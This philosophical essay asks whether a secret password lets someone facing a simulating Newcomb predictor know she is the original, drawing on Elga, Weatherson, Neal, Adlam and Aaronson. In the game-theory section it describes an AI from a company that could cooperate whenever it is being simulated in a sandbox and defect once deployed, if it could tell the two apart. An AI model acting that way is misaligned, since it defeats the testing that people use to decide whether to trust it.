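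The woman's evening at home corresponds to 9:00, and sitting in front of the boxes corresponds to 1:00. Once she believes the predictor has run a detailed copy of her, she believes that two beings remember choosing "marzipan" and that only one of them chose it. Someone with no reason to suspect copying is still in the 9:00 position and can keep trusting her memory.

She doesn't have to distrust it completely. In Elga's paper, Dr. Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him, complete with memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind. Elga says that he can trust these memories as an accurate record of what happened to Dr. Evil, while doubting that it happened to him. Similarly, someone who knows that a surgeon has given her another person's childhood memories can be confident that somebody once held a one-eyed teddy bear and that she never did. The woman can likewise be confident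 that some nine-year-old chose "marzipan".

Elga notes that this partial trust depends on the assumption that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. The man with the password can't assume this if he knows that the predictor fills gaps. He has to doubt that he chose "walnut", and also that anybody did.

A more modest objection, which Elga credits to the philosopher James Pryor, is that remembering the word should make the woman slightly more confident that she is the original. Elga rejects this view using the case of a man called Al. Experimenters duplicate Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. If the person who wakes ought to trust his memories of being Al, he should be confident that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. Al could predict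 the night before that whoever woke would be confident of this. In 100 such experiments, about 90 of the people who woke would be duplicates, and all 90 would be wrong.

Elga argues that Al was already sure somebody would wake with exactly these memories whichever way the coin landed, so finding that he has them gives him no evidence about the coin. The modest objection fails for the same reason, because Al has no grounds for even a slight increase in confidence.

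Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, disputes the diagnosis. When Al wakes, he has stray thoughts and sensations that he didn't foresee, and he doesn't know whether Al or the duplicate was more likely to have them. Weatherson infers that Al's credence that he is Al should become less definite, but gives no reason to raise it.

### Knowing the word and seeming to remember it

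The strongest reply is that the original and the copy have different evidence. The original knows that she chose "marzipan". The copy seems to remember choosing the word, but it can't know that it did, because it didn't. If evidence consists of what a person knows, then the original has evidence that the copy lacks, even if neither can tell.

Timothy Williamson holds this view of evidence, and Weatherson observes that Elga's argument requires rejecting it. Silins (2005), in *Deception and Evidence*, explains the disagreement using "internal twins", two people who share every belief, apparent experience and apparent memory. Evidential internalists think such twins must have the same evidence, and externalists think they might not. The table applies the two views to the woman and her copy, assuming the original knows she chose the word.

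| | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| What she or it seems to remember | choosing "marzipan" | choosing "marzipan" |
| Evidence according to internalists | "I seem to remember choosing it" | "I seem to remember choosing it" |
| Evidence if evidence is knowledge | "I chose it" | "I seem to remember choosing it" |
| Credence in being the original, if evidence is knowledge | 1 | same as before the check |

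The calculation with f(s, e) doesn't refute this, because an externalist will say it left out the relevant evidence. The probability that a copy chose "marzipan" at age nine is zero, so if "I chose it" is part of the original's evidence, that evidence proves the original isn't a copy.

The view is also less strange than it may sound. It holds that people with good evidence still have it even if other beings have bad evidence. Weatherson argues in his earlier paper that seeing a dagger gives a person different evidence from hallucinating one, even if the person hallucinating can't tell. In the blog post *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, the author says he can just tell that he isn't cold, whatever proportion of other beings are, and thinks he can likewise look and see that he is material rather than simulated.

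An externalist has to accept Williamson's conclusion that people are not always in a position to know what their evidence is. Silins explains that if an alert person could always tell, a deceived person could notice that the evidence was missing and work out that they were deceived. A copy could then search its mind for the knowledge that it chose "marzipan", fail to find it, and conclude that it was a copy, but nobody thinks that copies could do this.

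That makes it hard for the woman to use her evidence. In the abstract of *Scepticism and evidence* (2000), Williamson asks how a thinker can respect evidence without knowing what it is, and the woman's case illustrates the difficulty. The externalist would advise her to be certain that she is the original if she knows that she chose the word, and to stay at her starting credence if she only seems to remember choosing it. Both the original and the copy take the first half of this advice to apply to them.

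A commenter on a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends this sort of advice. The post, *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (2011), concerns the argument that we may be living in a simulation. The commenter grants that if everybody who claims to be Napoleon bets on it, all but one will go broke, but says that externalism can give the real Napoleon different advice from the rest. This is a fair defense of the real Napoleon's bet, which was a good one, but it doesn't help anyone who is trying to work out whether to bet. If the woman and a flesh-and-blood duplicate both follow the advice as they understand it, each will stake $99 to win $1 on being the original, so the original will gain $1 and the duplicate will lose $99.

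Silins discusses a puzzle that shows why the woman can't turn her knowledge into a test. Someone who sees that a dial reads 0.4 might reflect, "My evidence includes the fact that the dial reads 0.4. Evidence includes only truths. So the dial reads 0.4." The person seems to have found out what the dial reads by pure reflection. Silins doesn't think this refutes externalism, and an externalist can reply that the person already knew the reading from looking. The woman can make the same argument about "marzipan" and reach a true conclusion, which she already knew too if the externalist is right. The copy can follow the same steps from a false premise, with no way to tell that it is false, and conclude that it is the original.

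It is also doubtful that the original still knows she chose the word once she has learned about the copy. Bostrom (2005) argues along these lines in *The simulation argument*, a reply to Weatherson. If illusions are everywhere, and we know it, we can't simply trust appearances and call the result knowledge. Thomas, who himself prefers an externalist view of evidence, finds this defensible, but he admits that he has no compelling argument for it in his own case, where he doesn't assume that most people are simulated. The woman's case is easier because she knows that a being with a false memory of choosing "marzipan" exists, or existed a moment ago.

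Thomas also suggests that externalists can concede part of the point by distinguishing between what a person's evidence supports and what a reasonable but fallible person ought to believe. The original's evidence might support certainty that she is the original, but it would still be unreasonable for her to be certain, given how easily she could be wrong. This seems to be the best position for externalists here, since they can still say the evidence differs while giving up the claim that the woman can act on the difference.

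Even if externalism gave her usable evidence, the secrecy of the word would add nothing. If the original knows that she chose "marzipan", she also knows that she had toast for breakfast and went to school with her sister, and the copy did neither. Her whole family may know both facts. The philosopher John Campbell goes further and holds that two people looking at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate prison cells have different experiences, because each sees a different cup. Weatherson cites this as another view that would undermine Elga's argument. Someone who accepts Campbell's view can tell the original from the copy by the boxes in front of her, without a diary.

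### Copies without experience

The argument so far assumes that a copy has experiences. Someone who rejects functionalism can deny this, and Neal considers the possibility in a footnote. A detailed simulation of a person might be a zombie, the philosophers' term for a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences.

In that case the woman has a check that a copy can't pass. The probability that a copy has experiences is zero, so if she has them, she is certain to be the original. A zombie copy would still produce the sentence "I am conscious, so I must be the original." But this doesn't create the problem that the externalist's advice did, because on this view nobody in the simulation experiences anything. Anyone who notices an experience and draws the conclusion will therefore be right.

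Neal thinks a forecast made with a zombie should count the same as one based on categories, but he doesn't argue for this.

The woman can use this argument only if she knows that copies have no experiences. That is more plausible for a computer program than for a duplicate whose living brain matches hers atom for atom, so the argument gives her little reassurance if the predictor makes biological copies. If she only suspects that copies lack experiences, she can be somewhat more confident that she is the original, but the diary adds nothing to that confidence, because a copy without experiences would store "marzipan" and produce it on request as reliably as a conscious one.

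## How confident you should be that you are the original

Checking the diary word doesn't change the woman's credence that she is the original, so she needs to know what that credence should be beforehand. Suppose she knows that the predictor scanned her and ran exactly one faithful copy. The natural answer is 50%, because there are two of them and she can't tell which one she is. Elga argues for 50%, but not simply by appealing to this symmetry. Critics of the argument variously hold that the right answer is a range, any number she likes, or something well above 50%.

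### Equal credence within one world

Elga's principle of Indifference is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A centred world is a possible world with a person and a time marked in it. Two centred worlds are similar if they involve the same possible world and the people marked in them can't tell their situations apart, because they have the same apparent memories and their experiences feel the same.

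Equal credence can be right even when the marked times differ. O'Leary, waking in the trunk of his car, should give 1:00 and 2:00 equal credence. So the woman can't use the time to show that she is the original, even though the predictor runs its simulation before the original starts to deliberate. The simulated room has a clock that shows the copy the same time. If she reasons that the copy must have finished by now and that she is therefore the original, the copy reasons the same way.

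Elga rejects a stronger principle that would require equal credence in indistinguishable positions in different possible worlds. In some possible world, a brain in a vat has exactly your experiences. The stronger principle would require you to think you are as likely to be that brain as the person you take yourself to be, which Elga calls absurd. You can reasonably give very little credence to a hypothesis that contradicts most of what you believe about the world.

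A hypothesis about your position in a world you already believe in has no such protection. Elga illustrates this with a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that they all get their experiences from a program labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that many of the brains are in the same state of mind as he is, he should be confident that he is one of them.

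The woman can use Indifference only to divide her credence between being the original and being the copy, within a world that contains both. It doesn't determine how likely it is that the predictor made a copy, which depends on the predictor's method.

### Al and the biased coin

Elga's proof is about Al, who knows that researchers will duplicate him in his sleep and that he and the duplicate will wake in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, but in this version they duplicate Al and wake both people whatever the result. The coin is useful because it is easier to say what Al should believe about a coin than what he should believe about who he is. The argument has three premises about his credences when he wakes:

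1. His credence in heads is 10%. He knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, is 10%. The researchers make the duplicate either way, so learning who he is would tell him nothing about the coin.
3. His credence in heads is also 10% given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

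The third premise is the controversial one. Elga supports it with the coma case from the discussion of memory, in which only Al wakes if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that the condition in premise 3 is true, and his credence in heads should still be 10%.

To connect the two cases, Elga imagines that both people wake and that five minutes later the experimenters use the coin to decide which one to put into a coma. Whoever is still awake has just learned the condition in premise 3. Shortening the delay to thirty seconds and then to nothing gives us the coma case, and the right credence shouldn't change along the way.

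The remaining steps are algebra, where HA is Al's credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al, TD is his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate, and so on.

- Premise 2 says that HA / (HA + TA) = 0.1.
- Premise 3 says that HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1.
- The two fractions have the same top and the same value, so TA = TD.
- By premise 1, TA + TD = 0.9, so each is 0.45.
- Putting 0.45 into premise 2 gives HA = 0.05, and since HA + HD = 0.1, HD is 0.05 too.

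| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |
| Total | 50% | 50% |

The same even split follows for any chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1. The coin doesn't affect the duplication, so Al should also divide his credence evenly when there is no coin.

The even split depends on the earlier argument that remembering a secret is not evidence of being the original. If it were evidence, premise 3 would be false.

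### More copies, and a predictor that only sometimes simulates

Indifference applies to every pair of similar positions, so with N copies it gives you a credence of 1 in N + 1 that you are the original. In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam describes seven duplicates who wake with their hair dyed different colors of the rainbow, after the experimenters have destroyed the original body. If Indifference is right, each duplicate should give every color a credence of 1/7 before looking in a mirror. A predictor that ran nine copies of the woman to guard against computing errors would lower her credence in being the original to 10%.

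The number of copies may also depend on chance. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which the predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. The prediction is right half the time on heads and always on tails, so the predictor is 75% accurate.

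The chooser could now be the original after heads, the original after tails, or the copy after tails. Philosophers apply two rules to cases like this, each named after a rival answer to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

- Halfing keeps the credence in each result of the toss at 1/2, because the chooser was going to face the boxes either way and learns nothing by doing so. It then divides the 1/2 for tails between the original and the copy, so the chance of being simulated is 1/4.
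- Thirding weights each result by how many positions it contains. Heads contains one and tails two, so tails gets 2/3. Dividing that between the original and the copy gives a chance of 1/3 of being simulated.

Cooper and colleagues note that both rules split credence evenly between copies within a world. Halfers and thirders can therefore both accept Elga's principle, and they disagree only about the coin.

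Halfing and thirding give closer answers as the predictor improves. If the predictor guesses at random whenever it doesn't simulate, and its accuracy is R, it must simulate a share s = 2R − 1 of choosers. With one copy each, the chance of being a copy is s/2 under halfing and s/(1 + s) under thirding.

| Accuracy | Share simulated | Chance of being a copy (halfing) | Chance of being a copy (thirding) |
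|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% | 44% |
| 99% | 98% | 49% | 49.5% |

The number of copies makes a much bigger difference. If tails led to nine copies instead of one, halfing would give a 45% chance of being a copy and thirding about 82%. With more copies still, the halfer's figure would never exceed 50%, while the thirder's would approach certainty. Rules for self-location matter just as much in the debate about whether we live in a simulation. Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers both conclude that this is moderately likely. Lewis and Fallis (2023), in *Simulation and self-location*, argue that the same premises make it almost certain under orthodox reasoning about self-location. (This is Peter Lewis, not David.)

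Neal considers the case for thirding conclusive. One argument is that under halfing, Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, although she is in the same position as anyone else who has slept well and has to predict a fair coin. Halfing would have a similarly odd result for the woman. If a trustworthy message told her that she was the original, her credence that the predictor had only guessed would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Under thirding, her credence after the message would be 1/2.

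In another of Neal's arguments, a Prince shares Beauty's room and wakes on both days however the coin lands. When he finds her awake, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3, because he was twice as likely to find her awake if the coin landed tails. Beauty has the same information, so Neal sees no reason for her to disagree.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal prefers a rule he calls full non-indexical conditioning, which doesn't count positions. Under it, you take into account everything you remember, however trivial, but only as evidence that somebody with those memories exists, leaving out the fact that you are that person.

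At first this looks promising for the diary, because private details affect the probabilities the rule gives. Neal imagines that you join an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely beforehand. Alone in a room, you toss a coin three times and record heads, tails, tails. If you knew only that some subject recorded this sequence, you would think 20 subjects about seven times as likely as one. But you also know that some subject has your hair color, went to a school like yours and shares your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that any particular subject matches all this is tiny, so the chance that somebody does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. Twenty subjects are then 20 times as likely as one, the same answer you would get by considering that you were recruited.

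The details work here because nobody else has them. "Marzipan" would work in an ordinary experiment, but the predictor's copy remembers it too. Neal accepts this about Newcomb's problem, writing of the simulated being that "you have no way of knowing that you are not this being". The woman also can't use the rule to work out which of two people with identical memories she is, because the rule leaves out any fact about which one is her.

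The rule can still affect how likely she should think it is that the 75% predictor's coin landed tails. Neal points out that Beauty's two wakings can differ in small, random ways. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Tails gives Beauty two wakings, and so two chances to have exactly the experiences she is having, which makes tails twice as likely as heads. The same holds for the woman if her copy's experience differs from hers in such ways. If the simulation reproduces her experience exactly, the second run adds no new chance, and the rule leaves heads and tails at 1/2 each. The secret word doesn't change either result, because it makes her exact experiences rarer by the same factor on heads and on tails.

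The fly can't replace the password either. If the original's fly goes up and the copy's goes down, the two women have different evidence, but neither knows which way the original's fly went.

### Ignorance without a number

Weatherson thinks Indifference treats uncertainty as if it were risk. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for assigning a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson counts questions about which duplicate you are as cases of uncertainty, like the nuclear attack, and represents a person's attitude to them by a range of probabilities. Al could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the range 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1.

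This also gives Weatherson a reply to the coma case. Mack picks a horse by rolling a fair die. Jane knows nothing about horses, so she has no definite probability that horse 2 will win, but she puts the chance that the die lands 2 at 1/6. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she no longer has a definite probability for the die either. Likewise, whoever wakes in the coma case learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson says that how the coin landed then becomes as uncertain as whether that person is Al.

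The horse race shows that this position is consistent, but not that Al is in Jane's situation. Horses differ in speed, so there are facts Jane doesn't know that would favor one over another. It is less clear what Al doesn't know, apart from which of the two he is.

Weatherson also argues that Indifference breaks down when there are infinitely many duplicates. If Dr. Evil numbers them and considers himself equally likely to be each one, he must give each number probability zero, but the probabilities should add up to one. This objection doesn't apply to the woman if she knows that the predictor ran a finite number of copies.

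Of these views, Weatherson's comes closest to letting a secret count, because he allows Al's stray thoughts on waking to make Al's credence less definite, though not higher. Remembering "marzipan" doesn't have even this effect for a woman who knows that the copying is faithful, because she knows that the copy was certain to remember it too.

### No required credence

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that rationality doesn't require any particular credence about which duplicate you are. When someone wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, the question is really how long a certain human being slept. A physical process settled the answer, and what we know about such processes makes some credences better than others. Adlam calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating. The woman's uncertainty is purely self-locating, because she may know every physical fact about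 the original and the copy, and no process determined which one she would be. She therefore has no process to guess about, unlike someone who reasonably assigns equal credences to the faces of a die and can test that guess by rolling it.

Adlam uses this distinction against premise 3. In the coma case the coin determines who wakes, so the uncertainty is superficial and 10% is the right credence in heads. When both people wake, they have pure uncertainty about who is who, and Adlam denies that the 10% carries over. We normally assume that your credence in something, given a condition, is the credence you should have once you learn that the condition is true. Adlam thinks this assumption fails when the new information turns pure uncertainty into superficial uncertainty. This is a serious drawback, because it gives up the usual rule for learning from evidence in a case where Al seems to learn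 something ordinary.

According to Adlam, betting doesn't settle the matter because it only shows whose winnings people care about. Suppose the experimenters give five unconscious copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each in proportion to its number. Each copy wakes and bets on which number it has. They win the most in total if they all bet on 1, since two of them will be right. But if they care about winnings in proportion to the winner's weight, they may do better to all bet on 10. If the predictor deletes the copy before it can spend anything, the woman might likewise ignore the copy's winnings and bet as if she were certain she was the original.

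Adlam's view allows a rational woman to be 99% confident that she is the original. But it allows her the same confidence without a diary, and it allows her copy to be just as confident of being the original.

The argument applies only when the duplicates' experiences are exactly alike. Adlam says that if one hair dye makes the eyes sting, a duplicate with sore eyes faces the ordinary question of whether the stinging dye is the blue one. The man whose scan blurred his password is in a similar position. He and his copy remember different words, so Indifference doesn't strictly apply to them, but he can ask whether "walnut" is the word the original chose or the one the software made up. If he knows nothing that favors either answer, he can reasonably give each 50%, as with any ordinary question.

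But he might know something about the software. Suppose half of all originals choose an uncommon word, and the software replaces the word with a common one in one copy out of ten. Then 50% of originals and 45% of copies remember an uncommon word, so remembering one should raise his credence in being the original from 50% to about 52.6%. Secrecy helps a little here, since the predictor couldn't look the word up when the scan failed. However, the evidence comes from the kind of word he remembers and what he knows about the software, not from passing his own check.

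### A bias against being deceived

In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues examine a view they call Center Bias, which gives less credence to positions whose occupants are massively deceived. It would put the woman's starting credence well above 50%. The view is attractive partly because of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, have a random experience and vanish a moment later. If a scientific theory implies that most beings with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, then under indifference you must either reject the theory or conclude that you are probably hallucinating. With Center Bias, you could accept the theory and still think that you are an ordinary person.

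The size of the bias is a discount factor. If it is 0.1, you give a deceived position a tenth of the credence you give an undeceived one in the same world. The woman's copy seems to count as deceived, because it thinks it has a body and is sitting in a real room. If so, she should be 10/11, or about 91%, confident that she is the original when there is one copy. Her confidence should fall to 50% with ten copies and to about 9% with a hundred. For the 75% predictor, the chance of being simulated would fall from 1/4 to 1/22 in the halfer's version of the view and from 1/3 to 1/21 in the thirder's.

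Dogramaci and colleagues find that the bias creates its own puzzles. In one of their cases, an undeceived person lives in a green room on Monday and dies that night. A fair coin toss then determines who lives on Tuesday. If it lands heads, it will be someone deceived by green light in a white room, and if tails, someone in a room that really is green. With a discount factor of 0.1, the halfer's version implies that a person who knows it is Monday should be 20/31, or about 65%, confident that the coin, which has not been tossed yet, will land heads. The thirder's version avoids this result.

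Both versions give implausible results in a simpler case. You are about to open your eyes and know that the wall in front of you will look red, but you think there is a 10% chance that it is a white wall under trick lighting. The lighting doesn't deceive you while your eyes are closed, so the discount applies to the trick only once you open them. In the thirder's version, opening your eyes lowers your credence in the trick from 10% to about 1%, even though you see exactly what you expected.

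A defender could reply that someone fooled by a lamp isn't deceived in the relevant sense. But Dogramaci and colleagues know of no principled, non-circular definition of deception that discounts Boltzmann brains without also discounting such people. They don't decide between indifference and bias.

If the woman adopts the bias, her 91% confidence that she is the original does not depend on the diary. She applies the discount because the copy is deceived, regardless of what either of them remembers. The copy can apply the same discount, and will then be just as confident that it is the original.

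## Random secrets, uncopyable states and outside witnesses

A secret could show the woman that she is the original only if her copy lacked it and she could tell that she had it. "Marzipan" fails because the copy has it too. Whether another secret could work depends on where it comes from.

| Origin of the secret | Example | Does a faithful copy have the same one? | Can either of them tell who she is? |
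|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the scan | "marzipan" | Yes | No |
| Reasoned out after the scan | "otter-lamp" | Yes | No |
| Drawn by chance after the scan | the results of twenty random coin tosses | Almost certainly not | No |
| Supplied afterwards from outside | a truthful friend's report that her coin tosses match his notes | No, unless the predictor fakes the friend | Yes, if she knows that the friend is real |

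The private resolve is no better than "otter-lamp", because the woman reaches it by thinking and her copy thinks the same thoughts. Chance and outside help are more promising, because neither is in her head when the predictor scans it and the predictor can't work out either one from what it finds there.

### Secrets drawn by chance

Suppose the woman tosses a coin twenty times after the scan and uses the results as her password. An ordinary coin may not be random enough. Neal points out that a predictor that simulates a participant's surroundings might also simulate the coins accurately. How a coin lands depends on how the thumb strikes it and how the air moves, and a very detailed simulation of the room would include both.

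A quantum device would work better for her, and *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) explains why no scan could reveal its results in advance. The argument uses a game in which two players who cannot communicate each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and answer with a bit. They win by giving different answers if both received a 1, and the same answer otherwise. Players who settle their answers beforehand can win at most 75% of the time. If each player instead measures one of a pair of entangled particles, whose results are correlated by quantum mechanics, they can win about 85% of the time.

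Experiments since the 1980s have confirmed that entangled particles beat limits of this kind. The particles therefore can't have carried their answers from the start, unless they signal faster than light or are correlated with the devices that pick the questions. Cryptographers use this result to certify random bits. If two separated devices pass the right statistical tests, nobody could have known their output in advance.

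The predictor's computer also has to give the copy results, so it draws its own. The two women then get different strings, except for a 1 in 1,048,576 chance that all twenty bits match. The copy's device also passes its tests, because a computer that calculates both simulated particles together can make them win 85% of the time.

So the original now has a secret that her copy lacks, but she can't tell from it that she is the original. Suppose her string begins 0110. The original and the copy each had one chance in 1,048,576 of getting this string, so the likelihood ratio is 1, just as it was when she checked her diary word. She can be practically certain that the other woman has a different string without knowing which of them is the original.

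She could use the string as evidence of whether she is the original only if the predictor's simulated coins behaved differently from real ones. If she knew that simulated coins land heads 60% of the time, twelve heads in twenty tosses would lower her credence in being the original from 50% to about 40%, while ten heads would raise it to about 60%. But the predictor can remove this clue by using a better random number generator.

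### Letting chance make the choice

A random password has no effect on the boxes unless the woman uses it to choose. She might decide to take one box if her string has an odd number of ones and both boxes otherwise. Even a perfect copy would then match her choice only half the time.

Nozick excluded randomizing in 1969 with a special rule. If the predictor foresees that someone will randomize, it leaves the opaque box empty. The rule also applies to someone who plans to take one box if the next object she sees is blue. Anyone the predictor expects to randomize can therefore win at most $1,000.

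Neal considers the rule unmotivated. People often randomize in games, and it would be odd to leave the box empty for anyone who used logarithms in deciding. But he agrees that effective randomizing spoils the standard problem. Suppose half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8, the other half do so with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart. It forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80% of the time. A participant who has just settled on 0.8 can work out that the million is in the box. For her, the forecast is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. The usual argument for one-boxing requires the forecast to be 80% accurate for each choice separately, which is no longer true.

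In his 2005 post, Aaronson handles coin flips without banning them. The chooser takes one box with probability p. The predictor can't foresee the flip, but it knows p and puts the million in the opaque box with the same probability. This gives four possible outcomes:

| Predictor | Chooser | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| fills the box | takes one | p² | $1,000,000 |
| fills the box | takes both | p(1 − p) | $1,001,000 |
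| leaves it empty | takes one | p(1 − p) | $0 |
| leaves it empty | takes both | (1 − p)² | $1,000 |

The expected payoff simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p). That is $500,500 for a fair coin, $900,100 if p is 0.9, and $1,000,000 if the chooser always takes one box. Neal observes that EDT and CDT still disagree in this version, since EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0. However, the predictor's accuracy can now be as low as 50%.

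A predictor that uses thought simulation doesn't have to calculate p. It can run one copy, let the copy flip its own random coin, and fill the box according to what the copy does. The copy takes one box with probability p, so the payoffs are the same as in the table. Neal shows that they change if the predictor runs three copies and follows the majority.

### What a simulator can learn about a random player

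Game theorists have studied how much it matters whether a simulator can foresee the other player's random choices. They are mainly interested in AI agents, whose code others may be able to run before dealing with them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) assumes that the simulator learns exactly what the other player will do.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage the money. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks out, nobody gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble would usually defect, so Alice walks out.

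Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. This creates a new equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Bobble tells the AI to defect 7% of the time. Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and trusts it without checking with probability 1/6. Her expected gain is $16,250 and Bobble's is $25,000.

Neither side can gain by changing strategy. If Alice trusts Bobble blindly, she can expect 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000, or $16,250. If she simulates Bobble, she avoids the loss but pays a $7,000 fee, so she can expect 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and the same on average by defecting, 1/6 × $150,000. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 at any positive fee below $20,000, so lowering the fee changes only how often Bobble defects.

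Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't learn whether it is in the sandbox or can't act on that knowledge. A working secret would violate this assumption. If the AI could check for a password that no copy could share, Bobble could instruct it to defect only if it had the password and to cooperate otherwise. Alice would see cooperation in every simulation, then lose her money when she trusted the real AI.

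Simulation can provably benefit both players in a broad class of trust games. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it benefits only the simulator. It can hurt both players if their cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that learns only the probabilities of a player's moves. Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors, and it picks its move with an internal random number generator. A simulator that can foresee the generator's output wins every time, but one that learns only that each move has probability 1/3 gains no advantage. If Bob instead makes the random choice himself and sends a robot that always plays rock, both kinds of simulator will beat it. A random choice protects a player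 only if it is made after the simulation, which is also why the woman has to toss her coins after the scan.

The player also needs a good source of randomness. In a similar game, matching pennies, language models choose almost the same way every time unless they have an external randomizer, according to *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026).

In a trust game, unpredictable randomness can destroy the benefit of simulation. In the 2024 version, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if she trusts his robot and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and he gains that amount. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000. Bob could send a robot that always cooperates, but he would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after seeing that figure. The same reasoning leads him to lower the rate to about 83.5%. At that rate, trusting the robot gains Alice about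 $200 on average, so she would still trust it if she had already paid for the simulation. But $200 is less than the $2,000 cost, so she has no reason to simulate. Without simulation, Bob's robot will defect, so Alice walks away.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this weaker kind of simulation can't create equilibria that are better for both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. It can help if Alice can trust the robot partially, with smaller possible gains and losses, without the robot knowing that she has done so. Bob then has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation rate from falling below about 88.3%, because Alice would switch from full to partial trust and he would earn less. At 88.3%, full trust is worth about $6,000 to her, which is more than the simulation costs. In some games where the simulated player needs privacy, both players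 do better when the simulator learns only the probabilities than when it can foresee the draw.

All of these results concern what a player will do. Unpredictable randomness can keep the player's choice secret from a simulator, but it doesn't help the player find out whether the game is real.

### States that nobody can copy

Tossing coins after the scan works because it adds something the predictor couldn't have recorded. The woman might hope for stronger protection from something already inside her that no scan can copy. Quantum mechanics allows such things to exist.

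The simplest quantum system is a quantum bit, or qubit. Its state is a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are its two basic states and the numbers α and β determine how likely a measurement is to give 0 or 1. Measuring the qubit yields a single bit and destroys the rest of the information in α and β. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical procedure can take a qubit in an unknown, arbitrary state and produce two qubits in that state.

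The proof relies on quantum evolution being linear, which means that a machine's effect on a combination of states follows from its effect on each part. Suppose a machine copies the basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. The two lines below compare the machine's output for a combination of these states with two true copies of that combination.

- What the machine produces: α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩
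- Two true copies: α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

The machine's output matches two true copies only if α or β is zero. If α and β are equal, the machine's two qubits always give the same result when measured, while two true copies would disagree half the time.

The no-cloning theorem applies only to unknown states, since anyone who knows how to prepare a qubit can prepare another in the same state. An unknown state can still be moved. Quantum teleportation transfers it to a distant receiver, but the sender has to make a measurement that destroys the original.

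In a comment on his 2005 post, Aaronson wrote that a predictor that knew the quantum state of your brain could calculate the probabilities of your choices, which is all it needs in the coin-flip version. He added, with a smiley, that one could argue the predictor couldn't learn this state without violating the no-cloning theorem. He explored that idea at length in his 2013 essay, though he remains skeptical of it and regards it as an open scientific question.

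Aaronson is looking for uncertainty that nobody can express in agreed probabilities, the kind that Weatherson sees in questions about duplicates. He calls a qubit a "freebit" if even the best possible physical description leaves this kind of uncertainty about it. Ordinary quantum randomness isn't enough. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probabilities very precisely, and Aaronson thinks a person whose choices followed known probabilities would be as mechanical as one whose choices were fixed.

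A freebit's uncertainty has to go back to the initial state of the universe, with nothing along the way that a predictor could have measured instead. If the qubit came from a laser in the next room, for example, a predictor could measure the laser and work out the probabilities. Aaronson considers photons of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, as possible carriers, but raises two problems. The photons began travelling freely about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so a freebit would have had to survive the hot period before that. And someone deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would seem to lose this freedom until they came back up.

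The freebit would also have to affect a decision. One photon might slightly shift a few molecules near an ion channel in a neuron, which could make the neuron fire and eventually change what the person does. Aaronson doesn't know how long this would take. If the photon also had other visible effects, a predictor could learn about it from those without touching the brain.

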